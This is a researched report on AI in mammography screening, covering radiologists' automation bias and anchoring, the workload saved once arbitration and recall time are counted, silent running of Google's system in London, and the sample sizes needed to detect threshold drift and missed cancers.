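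This order encourages anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first piece of information. Without AI, the three least experienced readers rated the spots that the AI falsely marked as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they did so in seven, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly normal" rating 19 times both with and without AI. Anchoring also helped, since the least experienced readers' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. But many of the readers worried little about aneurysms the AI might miss, because they assumed its makers had set it to be highly sensitive.

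*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI misses something. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same images with marks from Lunit's AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases in which it had marked something in a healthy woman.

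The median reader found 71% of the AI-missed cancers (ten) alone but only 39% (between five and six) with AI. For healthy women whom the AI had falsely marked, however, specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, perhaps because readers took a low score beside a mark to mean that the area was probably harmless. In an example that AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces, the AI's false marks had scores of only 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged that woman without AI, but only two did with it.

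The experiment is small, and every reader did the AI round last. With AI, the readers flagged fewer of the cancers it had missed and fewer healthy women, which would also happen if they had simply become more reluctant to flag anything. Hall (2026) adds in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little practice with such software. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze paused on the AI-missed cancers 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This 6% drop seems too small to explain such a loss of sensitivity, so the readers may have looked at many of the cancers and wrongly dismissed them.

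In another experiment, experience appeared to protect fully against wrong AI estimates. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate for a cancer was wrong, junior trainees recommended the right next step in 48% of cases, compared with 92% when it was correct. Advanced trainees did no worse with a wrong estimate than with a correct one. But the descriptions spelled out the findings, so the trainees didn't have to search an image. It is easier to see that a written finding doesn't fit a low risk estimate than to notice an unmarked cancer on an image.

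AI can also direct attention usefully. In an eye-tracking study at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, according to Technology Networks. DOTmed reports that the radiologists identified cancer more accurately with AI and spent more time on the areas that contained lesions. Low scores seemed to reassure them, so they moved faster through normal cases. This saves time when the score is right, but it raises the risk that they will miss a cancer the AI has wrongly scored low.

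### Reading times in PRAIM

In PRAIM, radiologists saw a "normal" tag before they opened an image. Eisemann and colleagues report a median reading time of 16 seconds for tagged examinations, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a high score, and 99 seconds for those that scored high enough to trigger the safety net.

These times alone can't show that the tag made radiologists less vigilant. Normal-looking images take less time to read even without a tag. The researchers couldn't time the control group, so nobody knows how long radiologists would have spent on the same images without the AI viewer. The 99 seconds include any second look after an alert. Radiologists also chose when to use the viewer, which offered a separate list of tagged examinations for faster reading. Even if the tag were proven to save time, that wouldn't show that radiologists had overlooked anything, since a quick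 look may be enough for an easy image.

The number of cancers found is better evidence. Among tagged examinations, the detection rate was about 45% lower in the AI group than in the control group, where radiologists couldn't see the tag. Taib's readers' sensitivity to cancers the AI missed fell by the same proportion, but the match may be a coincidence, because PRAIM's counts are small and unadjusted. If the tag caused the whole difference, radiologists missed about 6 cancers per 100,000 women screened because of it, equivalent to 1% of the cancers found. Even a large change in how people read the examinations the AI gets wrong does limited harm if the AI is rarely wrong.

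### Lists with more or fewer cancers

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Any triage that gives people a different mix of images can therefore change how they read those images, even if they never see the AI's output.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested an extreme case. Three radiologists double-read 758 old screening mammograms from Stockholm, half of them from women with cancer, and discussed any image that either reader flagged. Nobody had told them how common cancer was among these women. Six weeks later they repeated the readings with Lunit's AI. The figures below are for the radiologists' recall decisions and the AI's flags.

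| Who read the images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists would have recalled a third of the healthy women, compared with 2% in the original screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and unconsciously lowered their threshold for recall. The radiologists may also have chosen recall more often because they had no earlier mammograms for comparison and because a false alarm in the experiment led to no real recall.

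The AI then moved the radiologists' judgements back towards those of ordinary screening. Its threshold came from an earlier study and matched the average radiologist's specificity on normal lists. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found unaided. In the individual readings, they changed a flag to "normal" 168 times and "normal" to a flag only six times. In 57 of the 168 changes, the woman had cancer. The radiologists withdrew flags for subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, more readily than for obvious ones. Here automation bias considerably reduced false alarms but also led the radiologists to miss some cancers.

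Real lists are much less extreme. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, calculated for Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of screened women have cancer, removing half the images raises the share among the rest to only 0.8%. He wondered whether radiologists behave as if the increase were much larger.

Allocation triage can separate images much more sharply by cancer rate. Readers in MASAI, who knew the scores, found cancer in about 7% of the women with the top score but only 0.02% of those with scores from 1 to 7. The low-prevalence effect should make readers least careful with the low-scoring images, which have no second reader to correct mistakes. MASAI's total number of interval cancers can't show whether this happened.

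### Doubting correct flags

People who review an AI's flags may be too sceptical. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see the first reader's marks and had the final say. The first reader was an AI for a random half of the cases and another radiologist for the rest. The second readers knew whether it was an AI or a radiologist in a random half of the cases, chosen separately.

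The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI, after adjusting for whether the first reader was right. Most of this advantage came from second readers dismissing incorrect flags. But they also dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and none from radiologists. The arbitrators in London, who dismissed many of the AI's correct flags, may have had a similar attitude.

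The second readers' scepticism depended on what the AI had marked. They dismissed 63% of its false marks on large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Their scepticism did not make up for the AI's many false alarms. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The readers may also have been more alert than usual because the set contained so many cancers.

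Fear of legal trouble can instead make clinicians defer to an AI. In the aneurysm study, two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to follow up an AI's flag even if they doubted it. A service can therefore defer too much to some flags and distrust others too much, depending on what the AI has flagged and who might later ask why somebody ignored it.

### When does following the AI improve the result?

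Blindly following an AI helps if the AI is better than the decision process it influences. In the earlier example, one person catches 75% of cancers, the AI catches 80%, and their errors are independent. Suppose people adopt the AI's decision in a share *f* of their disagreements with it, whether or not it is right.

A single reader would miss 20% of all cancers that the AI marks, and would flag 15% that the AI leaves unmarked. Following the AI therefore gives:

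single reader with AI: sensitivity = 75 + 20*f* − 15*f* = 75 + 5*f*

When the AI is the second reader, only the arbitrators see its decisions. They normally keep 70% of the disputed cancers, and the pathway finds 84.5%. If they adopt the AI's decision in a share *f* of disputes, they give up some of the cancers that only the person flagged (10.5% of all cancers) and recall some that only the AI flagged and they would have dismissed (6%):

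AI as second reader: sensitivity = 84.5 − 10.5*f* + 6*f* = 84.5 − 4.5*f*

More deference to the AI therefore helps the single reader but harms the double-reading pathway. Once *f* exceeds about 0.44, the pathway finds less than the 82.5% of cancers that two people would find. If people always follow the AI, both formulas give 80%, the AI's own sensitivity.

The AI raises the single reader's overall sensitivity but lowers it among women whose cancers the AI misses. If *f* is 0.45, about the share that Taib's results imply for unmarked cancers, overall sensitivity rises from 75% to about 77%, while sensitivity among those women falls from 75% to 41%. The reader may also follow the AI more often when it marks a cancer than when it doesn't, or the reverse. If the reader dismisses 45% of the unmarked cancers that he or she would have caught alone, the AI raises overall sensitivity only if the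 reader accepts more than about a third of its marks on cancers that he or she would have missed.

People can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old language model, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. This was a single trial, and diagnosing from a case history differs from searching an image, but the result shows why researchers can't estimate a team's performance from how well its members do alone.

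Another approach is to divide the cases between people and AI instead of having them judge each case together. The ASCO Post's *Collaborative Strategy Involving AI, Human Task-Sharing Could Help Minimize Mammogram Costs* reports on a study by Ahsen and others that favours this approach. Dividing the cases stops the AI from influencing how a person reads an image, but it also means that no person checks the images the AI handles alone.

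### Do people lose their skill?

Working with AI may also affect how well people do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors who had begun using AI regularly. In examinations without AI, these doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they began using AI regularly, according to Sánchez.

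The study compared one period with an earlier one, so a different mix of patients or other changes at the clinics might explain some of the fall. It also may not have measured a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues point out in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) that the doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time. The doctors may have searched less actively because they were used to the marks, and might have recovered once they stopped using AI.

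Pedersen and colleagues tested this in Norway by following 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more across 5,013 examinations.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

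Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Budzyń and colleagues reported a fall equivalent to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside this interval. A lasting loss of that size is therefore unlikely in the Norwegian group, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

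The result is less reassuring than it looks. AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice in the last phase than in the first, so normal learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

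AI might help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI later performed better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

None of these studies concerned mammography, but they suggest testing how well radiologists read mammograms without AI during a period when they use it for most of their work. A service needs to know this because its radiologists will have to read without it when the system breaks down or can't process a woman's images.

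### Which remedies work?

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own judgement before opening the AI's output. This is one breast radiologist's opinion, but it fits the evidence on anchoring. Radiologists read first in both PRAIM's safety net and the Korean study AI-STREAM. Reading first can't remove every influence, because radiologists who know that an alert may follow could search less carefully. Reading in two steps may also take up some of the time that AI could have saved.

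Hiding low scores keeps them from making readers less careful, but arbitrators need the scores, which those in London didn't have. Dratsch, quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), suggests showing the probability of each result. A sensible compromise would be to hide low scores during the first reading and show high ones at arbitration. In allocation triage, radiologists can infer that an image's score was low if they know that nobody else will read it. The service could prevent this by waiting until the first reader has finished before revealing whether there will be a second.

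General warnings and training have had disappointing results. Sánchez reports that wrong advice still misled doctors trained in how AI works. A general warning also doesn't identify which results are wrong, and according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even when they knew that the system was unreliable.

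More specific information may help. In the experiment with four second readers, the radiologists had read a one-page summary of the AI's typical mistakes, and they dismissed its false marks fairly well. Knowing who had read first also raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 40%, after adjustment. But these results mainly show that people can learn to recognise false marks. It is harder to teach them to notice what an AI has left unmarked, because there is no mark to question.

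A service could also insert mammograms with known cancers that the AI missed into the ordinary worklist. Radiologists would then learn from experience that unmarked images aren't always normal, and the service would learn how many of these cancers they find. If it inserted one in every 200 images, a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year would see 25. Those 25 would give that radiologist's detection rate only to within about 20 percentage points, but combining results from ten such radiologists would give their average rate to within about six. In a programme that finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, however, the inserted cases would nearly double the number of cancers in the worklist, which might itself change how radiologists read.

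Feedback might have some of the same benefits. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people missed fewer rare targets when researchers gave them false feedback about their errors. A hospital shouldn't deceive its radiologists, but it could tell them about real missed cancers. Pesapane suggests writing a line each time the radiologist and the AI disagree. Over a year, this log would show where the tool fails locally. It would leave out cancers that both missed, so the service would still need to review its interval cancers.

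### Testing people when the AI is wrong

An evaluation should measure human performance separately on the cases where the AI is wrong. It needs to show what share of AI-missed cancers people find and what share of false flags they reject. Both figures need to be compared with how the same people, or a randomised control group, read those images without AI. In Taib's experiment, readers found 39% of the cancers the AI missed, but they had found 71% without AI.

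Live screening is a poor place to measure how radiologists respond to the AI's errors because cancers missed by the AI are so rare. A trial comparing radiologists who could see PRAIM's "normal" tag with radiologists who couldn't would need about 260,000 tagged examinations in each group. That would give it an 80% chance of confirming a fall as large as PRAIM's difference, from 2.3 to 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations. Taib's team detected a fall with ten readers and 14 missed cancers. Test sets are therefore the practical way to measure this response, provided that the radiologists already have experience with the system and the display works as it does in the clinic.

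The evaluation must then use screening data to measure how often those errors occur. If an AI misses 20% of the cancers that a programme could find, and readers' detection of those missed cancers falls from 71% to 39%, the programme would miss an additional 6.4% of all the cancers it could find. If the AI misses only 5%, the additional loss would be 1.6%. The programme can compare this loss with the additional cancers that people find because of the AI's correct marks. It needs to update the calculation whenever the software, the threshold or the display changes, because each can change how often the AI is wrong or how readily people follow it.

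## How much work is saved, and where does it go?

When a study reports that AI reduced workload by 40% or 50%, it usually means that people read fewer images. Screening staff also arbitrate disputed cases, run assessment clinics for recalled women and keep the AI working. A change that reduces readings can add to any of these tasks. A simple account of the staff time saved is:

net time saved = readings avoided × time per reading − added arbitrations × time per arbitration − added recalls × clinic time per recall

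The time spent maintaining the AI is also subtracted from the total time saved. All times are staff time, so a two-minute discussion of a case between two people counts as four minutes.

### Two London centres

The experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which Google's AI replaced the second reader, counted readings and arbitrations at each centre.

| | Centre 1, two people | Centre 1, person and AI | Centre 2, two people | Centre 2, person and AI |
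| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readings | 46,038 | 23,019 (−50%) | 45,166 | 22,583 (−50%) |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 (+142%) | 2,558 | 3,125 (+22%) |

Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes as much staff time as five readings. At centre 1, the 1,267 added arbitrations would then take as much time as 6,335 readings. Subtracting these from the 23,019 readings avoided leaves a net saving of 16,684 readings, or 36% of the original number. The net saving is 44% at centre 2 and 40% across both centres.

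That 40% saving is a share of reading time only. Double reading also involves arbitration, and including arbitration time in the baseline reduces the saving to 34%. The larger NHS study of the same AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, accounted for both arbitration and the images that the AI couldn't process, and reported a 32% saving.

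The figure of five readings comes from older British research, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a reading took 25. But in London, pairs of readers did the arbitration. If each member of a pair spends 132 seconds, an arbitration takes as much reader time as about ten readings. However, reviewers in GEMINI dealt with 63% of the AI's additional flags in 30 seconds or less, so many disputes may be quick to settle. The next table shows how total reading and arbitration time changes with the time assumed per arbitration.

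| Staff time per arbitration | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 readings | −43% | −43% |
| 5 readings | −33% | −34% |
| 10 readings | −19% | −24% |
| 20 readings | +4% | −12% |

The AI stops saving time when an arbitration costs more than about 18 readings at centre 1 or 40 at centre 2.

### Why the arbitration rule matters

Centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements, so a woman flagged by both readers goes straight to the clinic. The published rates imply that two human readers both flagged about 750 women, while a person and the AI both flagged only about 360. Replacing the second reader with the AI therefore sent many women to arbitration whom two people would have agreed to recall, as well as women whom only the AI flagged. Centre 2 also arbitrates agreed recalls, so having fewer of them created no extra work there.

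The human readers also differed between the two centres. Before arbitration, at least one of the two readers flagged 11.2% of healthy women at centre 2, compared with 6.4% at centre 1. Warren and colleagues attribute such differences to the arbitration rules. Readers may flag more freely when they know someone will review every flag. The AI performed about the same at both centres, so it added more disputes at the centre where readers had previously had few.

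Before a service adopts another's workload figure, it must therefore check that the two share an arbitration rule. It can limit the added work by raising the AI's threshold, at the risk of missing cancers. When Google's system later ran on live cases at two London services without affecting care, the researchers aimed to keep the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the usual rate.

### Images the AI can't read

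Google's system couldn't process 8.7% of the London examinations, for example because the woman had breast implants or the examination had more or fewer than the standard four images. In GEMINI, the share was 10.4%. Two people still have to read these examinations, so the number of readings in London would fall by 46% instead of 50%. Including these examinations also reduces the saving in total reading and arbitration time from 34% to about 31%.

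Other systems may leave out far fewer women. In the MASAI trial, which included women with implants, the AI scored all but 0.7% of examinations (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

Even a few unreadable images mean a service must keep second readers available and reliably send them the right cases. Eight of the nine NHS services interviewed for the larger Google study used paper to show which reading came next. The national screening software also couldn't record the AI's results automatically.

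### Why MASAI kept more of its saving

In MASAI, the AI group needed 61,248 readings and the control group 109,692, a reduction of 44%. The AI group had slightly more consensus meetings, 2,023 compared with 1,958. The 44% seems to include these meetings already, with each counted as two readings. Reading every control examination twice takes only 105,744 readings, and the published total is higher by almost exactly two per consensus meeting. The AI group's total fits the same pattern. Even if a meeting took as much work as 12.5 readings, the saving would still be about 37%.

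The saving persisted in MASAI because radiologists could dismiss the AI's marks while reading and referred only difficult cases to a meeting. In London, every case flagged by the AI but not by the first reader went to arbitration. MASAI's radiologists recalled 39% of the women with the highest scores, although they had been told to recall all of them except obvious false alarms.

Dismissing marks still takes time, however, and MASAI counted readings instead of minutes. The trial mostly removed second readings of low-scoring images, which are probably quicker than average, so reading time could have fallen by less than 44%.

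### How recalls can cancel the saving

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated how much of radiologists' work is reading mammograms. They collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres, which together have 70.7 full-time radiologist positions and screened about 247,000 women in 2024. The radiologists also examine women with symptoms.

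| Task | Full-time years of work in 2024 | Share of radiologists' time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading screening mammograms | 6.5 | 9% |
| Consensus meetings | 2.9 | 4% |
| Assessing recalled women | 6.2 | 9% |
| Everything else | 55.1 | 78% |

Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 years of work, or about 4.5% of the radiologists' time. Reading took up 5% to 21% of their time, depending on the centre, so the benefit would vary considerably. These are rough estimates. Hovda and colleagues assumed one minute per reading instead of the measured average of 41 seconds, because some of the work happens outside the recorded time. They also counted positions that may have been vacant, which would understate reading's share of the work.

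If each recall takes 60 minutes of one radiologist's time and each reading takes one minute, one additional recall cancels 60 avoided readings. When AI replaces the second reader, one extra recall per 60 women screened would therefore use up all the reading time saved. In Norway, that would mean a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. AITIC's 63.6% reduction in readings came with about 220 more recalls, which at 60 readings per recall would cancel a third of the saving.

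The London results look different when clinic time is included. The next table applies the Norwegian assumptions to them, including 12.5 minutes of staff time per arbitration (two or three radiologists for five minutes each).

| Effect on staff time | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings avoided | 384 hours saved | 376 hours saved |
| Added arbitrations | 264 hours added | 118 hours added |
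| Change in recalls | About 140 hours saved | About 10 hours added |
| Net saving | About 260 hours | About 250 hours |

Centre 1 had the larger increase in arbitration but saved about as much work as centre 2, because its recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%. More cases went to arbitrators, who dismissed many flags that would otherwise have led to a clinic visit. The recall figures are uncertain, though, and their confidence intervals are compatible with about 50 to 230 hours of clinic time saved at centre 1, and with anything from about 90 hours saved to 90 hours added at centre 2. The study also used stored images, so no women attended a clinic as part of it.

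Some of the additional clinic time goes to finding cancers, which is the purpose of screening. Of the 83 additional recalls in MASAI's AI group, 76 were of women with cancer. A workload account should list these recalls separately from false alarms. Otherwise, missing cancers will make a system look more efficient, because it leads to fewer recalls.

### The cost of keeping the AI running

Someone has to test the AI locally, connect it to the hospital's computers, watch its recall rate and adjust the threshold when the X-ray equipment changes. Hovda and colleagues point out that these tasks often fall to radiologists, medical physicists and IT staff, many of whom are already in short supply. Hovda and colleagues don't subtract this time from their figure of 3.3 years.

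The British study *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* puts the AI's licence at £2.02 per screen and the IT, governance and staff time to run it at £3.89, nearly twice as much. The total of £5.91 is less than a quarter of the study's £25.11 estimate for the staff cost of one human reading.

But £25.11 is hard to reconcile with how long a reading takes. The study gives an average radiologist's salary of £113,962. Over the 1,260 working hours a year that Hovda and colleagues assume, that is about £1.50 per minute, before pensions and other employment costs. The £25.11 also allows for arbitration, locum staff and workload, and some of those costs may remain when a service removes a reading. If a service saved only the minute of reading, the AI would cost more than the radiologist's time it saved.

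The result is sensitive to this price. In a Swedish model, AI triage increased the cost of screening when a service could buy outside reading for €4.80 per examination (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025, *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*). Triage saved money overall only when the model included savings on cancer treatment, which depend on AI finding cancers earlier.

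### The work that remains

Screening radiologists now read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. With AI as second reader, arbitrating disagreements would make up much more of the job. Centre 1 had one arbitration for every 52 readings under double reading and one for every 11 with AI. If an arbitration takes as long as five readings, arbitration's share of staff time rises from 9% to 32% at centre 1 and from 22% to 41% at centre 2.

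Arbitration is harder to schedule than solo reading because two radiologists have to be free at the same time. It may also be more frustrating. The London readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 48% of the cases they arbitrated in the AI pathway. By the end, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey trusted the AI's information only "somewhat", the second-lowest of five options.

The remaining work may also fall to different people. Some NHS services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. If AI replaces radiographers as second readers in those services, radiographers will have less work and radiologists, whose average salary is two and a half times as high, will have more arbitration to do. Total staff time would fall, but the shortage of radiologists would get worse. Other services send some of their reading to outside companies. Using AI for those readings would reduce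 the bill without giving the hospital's own radiologists more time.

The time saved is easier to use where the same radiologists read images and run clinics. Deborah Cunningham, one of the researchers in the Google studies, says in Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* that the AI would free radiologists for hands-on tasks such as needle biopsies. In Norway, the 3.3 years saved would cover about half the time radiologists spend assessing recalled women. But spread over 16 centres, this is only about a fifth of a position at each, so no centre could manage with one fewer radiologist.

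The Royal College of Radiologists is right that AI won't fix the immediate need for more radiologists. According to the British economic evaluation, about one in four breast radiologists are expected to retire within five years. If British breast radiologists spend as small a share of their time on reading as those in Norway, an AI second reader would replace less than a fifth of the working time lost to those retirements.

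### Proving both claims together

An evaluation must prove that the same pathway both saves work and is safe, with the same threshold, staff and arbitration rule. Either claim is easy to meet alone, because a service could eliminate its reading workload by reading no images, or protect cancer detection by adding a third reader to every image.

A service that looks only at savings can lose some of the health benefit of AI, as the Swedish model shows. In its main scenario, one person read low-risk images, two people read the rest, and AI improved health by 10.8 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted for health). Screening costs fell most when the AI cleared low-risk images alone and one person read the others, but the health gain was then only 5.2 quality-adjusted life-years.

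Arbitration in London shows why the two results must come from the same pathway. With AI as second reader, the arbitrators handled 5,283 cases, or about 1,100 hours of work at the Norwegian rate. A manager could cut that time by recalling everyone the human reader or the AI flagged. Specificity would then fall from 96.8% to 88.2%, and clinics would need about 3,900 hours to see nearly 3,900 more healthy women.

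The randomised MASAI trial supported both claims, since Gommers and colleagues found a noninferior interval cancer rate in the same group that had fewer readings. EDITH's ISRCTN registration also lists a comparison of clinical effectiveness and cost-effectiveness across its three pathways. To be useful to a short-staffed service, that comparison should report hours separately for radiologists and radiographers, and include arbitration, clinics, unreadable images and AI upkeep.

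## How can a system be moved safely from one job to the next?

Nobody can prove that a pathway is safe and saves work until people have used it, yet using it exposes patients to any faults it has. Health services usually deal with this by giving an AI a series of jobs with less and less human backup, and collecting the evidence for each job during the one before. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* recommends testing an AI on the population it will serve before introducing it, then watching for drift, a change in its accuracy over time. The radiology societies think a system needs more monitoring the more autonomously it works.

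| Step | What it can reveal | What would justify the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective test | Missed cancers and false alarms at every threshold, with interval cancers already known | Enough accuracy for the planned role, on similar women and machines |
| Silent running | Whether the AI can read today's images, and how many it flags | A steady and acceptable flag rate, few unreadable images, and high scores for the cancers that people find |
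| Role with full human backup | How people respond to the AI's flags, and which cancers only the AI or only people find | Few cancers that people would have caught and the new pathway would lose |
| Role with less backup | Workload, changes in how people read, and interval cancers | A randomised trial or long follow-up without a rise in interval cancers |

An extra check is a safe third step, but it tends to make the AI look better than it is. The service sees a growing list of cancers that the AI added. But whether the service can remove a reader depends on the cancers that people found and the AI missed, so it has to keep recording the AI's result for those women too. In the German study of the extra check, Transpara added ten cancers but missed 13 that radiologists had found.

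Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, describe five levels of clinical autonomy and treat moving up to a higher level as optional. They would tie a system's authority to evidence from the place where it is used, and reduce or suspend that authority when the conditions that evidence depends on no longer hold.

### Google's silent run in London

Google's mammography AI had done well on stored NHS images. Between November 2023 and February 2024, it ran silently at 12 screening sites belonging to two London services. People read every image as usual, and the AI's output affected nobody's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports the results for 9,266 cases. The researchers had set the AI's thresholds using data from 2016. After about two weeks, they found the recall rates far too high and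 raised the thresholds.

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

If the AI had been second reader from the first day, it would have disagreed with the first reader on at least 7% of cases at each service. The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold roughly achieved this at service 1, but at service 2 the gap was still more than five points, so one adjustment wasn't enough.

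The AI had not become noticeably worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. By a standard measure, the chance that a breast with cancer scores higher than one without, it achieved 0.98 on both the old and new images. But the level of the scores had changed, so a threshold that suited the 2016 images flagged too many healthy women in 2023. A service can correct this kind of drift by moving the threshold. If the AI had started to rank cancers below normal images, no threshold would have helped, and Google might have had to retrain it. The silent run found only 73 cancers, though, so it could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

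New X-ray machines were one likely cause. Among the stored images, the AI recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those on an older one. Human readers had also changed since 2016 and now flagged fewer healthy women, especially at service 2. The share of women with cancer was higher after the adjustment than before, which makes the two periods harder to compare.

The study left out 1,612 of the 10,878 cases, and many of those left out would have needed a second human reader in live use. During the run, the AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the X-ray, while the first human reading took place two days later. The AI's result would therefore be ready early enough to use in choosing who reads an image.

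Silent running exposes a bad threshold or a missing data connection before either can harm anyone. An eight-year-old threshold is an extreme case, but a service that replaces its machines could face the same problem within weeks. Because nobody sees the output, silent running can't show how arbitrators would treat the AI's flags or whether readers would become less careful.

### Why weekly monitoring misses drift

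During the silent run, the two services found 23 and 50 cancers in eight to ten weeks, or between two and six a week each. If a service finds five a week and the AI flags 91% of them, as Google's did with screen-detected cancers in the stored images, the AI misses about one cancer every two weeks. If its sensitivity fell by ten points, it would miss about one a week, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

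The service would need about 65 cancers, which takes three months, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that fall. Detecting a five-point fall would take about 230 cancers, or most of a year. Checking the figures every week doesn't solve the problem, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

Finding a problem that affects only some women takes even longer. The Google study estimates that measuring the AI's sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group of women. It estimates that this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the study's own detection rate the number would be about 20,000 to 26,000. A single service might need many years to collect that many examinations from a small ethnic group. The researchers recommend looking at several time periods at once, including rolling windows, and overseeing the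 results centrally.

The AI's recall rate gives a much faster warning. The larger London service had roughly 650 cases a week, so if the AI's recall rate doubled from 6% to 12%, weekly flags would rise from about 40 to about 80, and staff would notice within a week. They should track the rate separately for each type of machine and for first and later screens, since a change in who attends can look like a change in the AI. But the AI could flag the usual number of women and still flag the wrong ones, which the recall rate would not show.

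Comparison with human readers exposed the problem in London. The AI recalled 12.3% of women, which was alarming because first readers had recalled only 5.3% of the same women. As a service relies more on the AI and less on human readers, this comparison weakens, though it is the service's best check on the AI. Rule-out triage removes it entirely for the images that the AI clears.

### How many images should people still read?

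Having two people read a random sample of the ruled-out images preserves some of the comparison, but only a large sample can reveal a gradual decline. The next table assumes that for every 10,000 images the AI rules out, it normally misses 1.7 cancers that people could find, as in the German PRAIM study. It gives the sample size needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase in that rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

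| Increase in cancers wrongly cleared | Ruled-out images that people must read |
| --- | --- |
| Tenfold | About 1,800 |
| Fivefold | About 6,500 |
| Twofold | About 54,000 |

At PRAIM's rule-out rate, a service that screens 100,000 women a year would need people to read nearly all of its ruled-out images to detect a doubling within a year, so the AI would save almost no work. If people read only one in ten of those images, detecting a doubling would take more than nine years, although detecting a fivefold increase would take only a little over one.

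Pooling across services makes the task manageable. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, so if every service used the same system, 54,000 images would be only about 4.5% of those ruled out. Detecting a doubling within three months would require sampling about 18%. A failure at one hospital or on one type of machine may not show up in a national average, so each service would still need to monitor its own recall rate and sample enough images to notice a breakdown.

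The programme should choose the sample at random and mix it into the ordinary worklist so that readers don't know which images belong to it. They may look less carefully at images they know an AI has cleared. The programme could take more images from just below the threshold, where missed cancers are probably most common, but it also needs some with the lowest scores, because a fault could give a cancer any score.

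Stored mammograms are a cheaper way to check software updates. If a programme keeps 500 mammograms with known cancers, it can run each new version on them overnight and measure its sensitivity to within about three percentage points. This would reveal a bad update before it reached any patients. It wouldn't reveal a problem with a new X-ray machine, because the stored images would all come from older ones.

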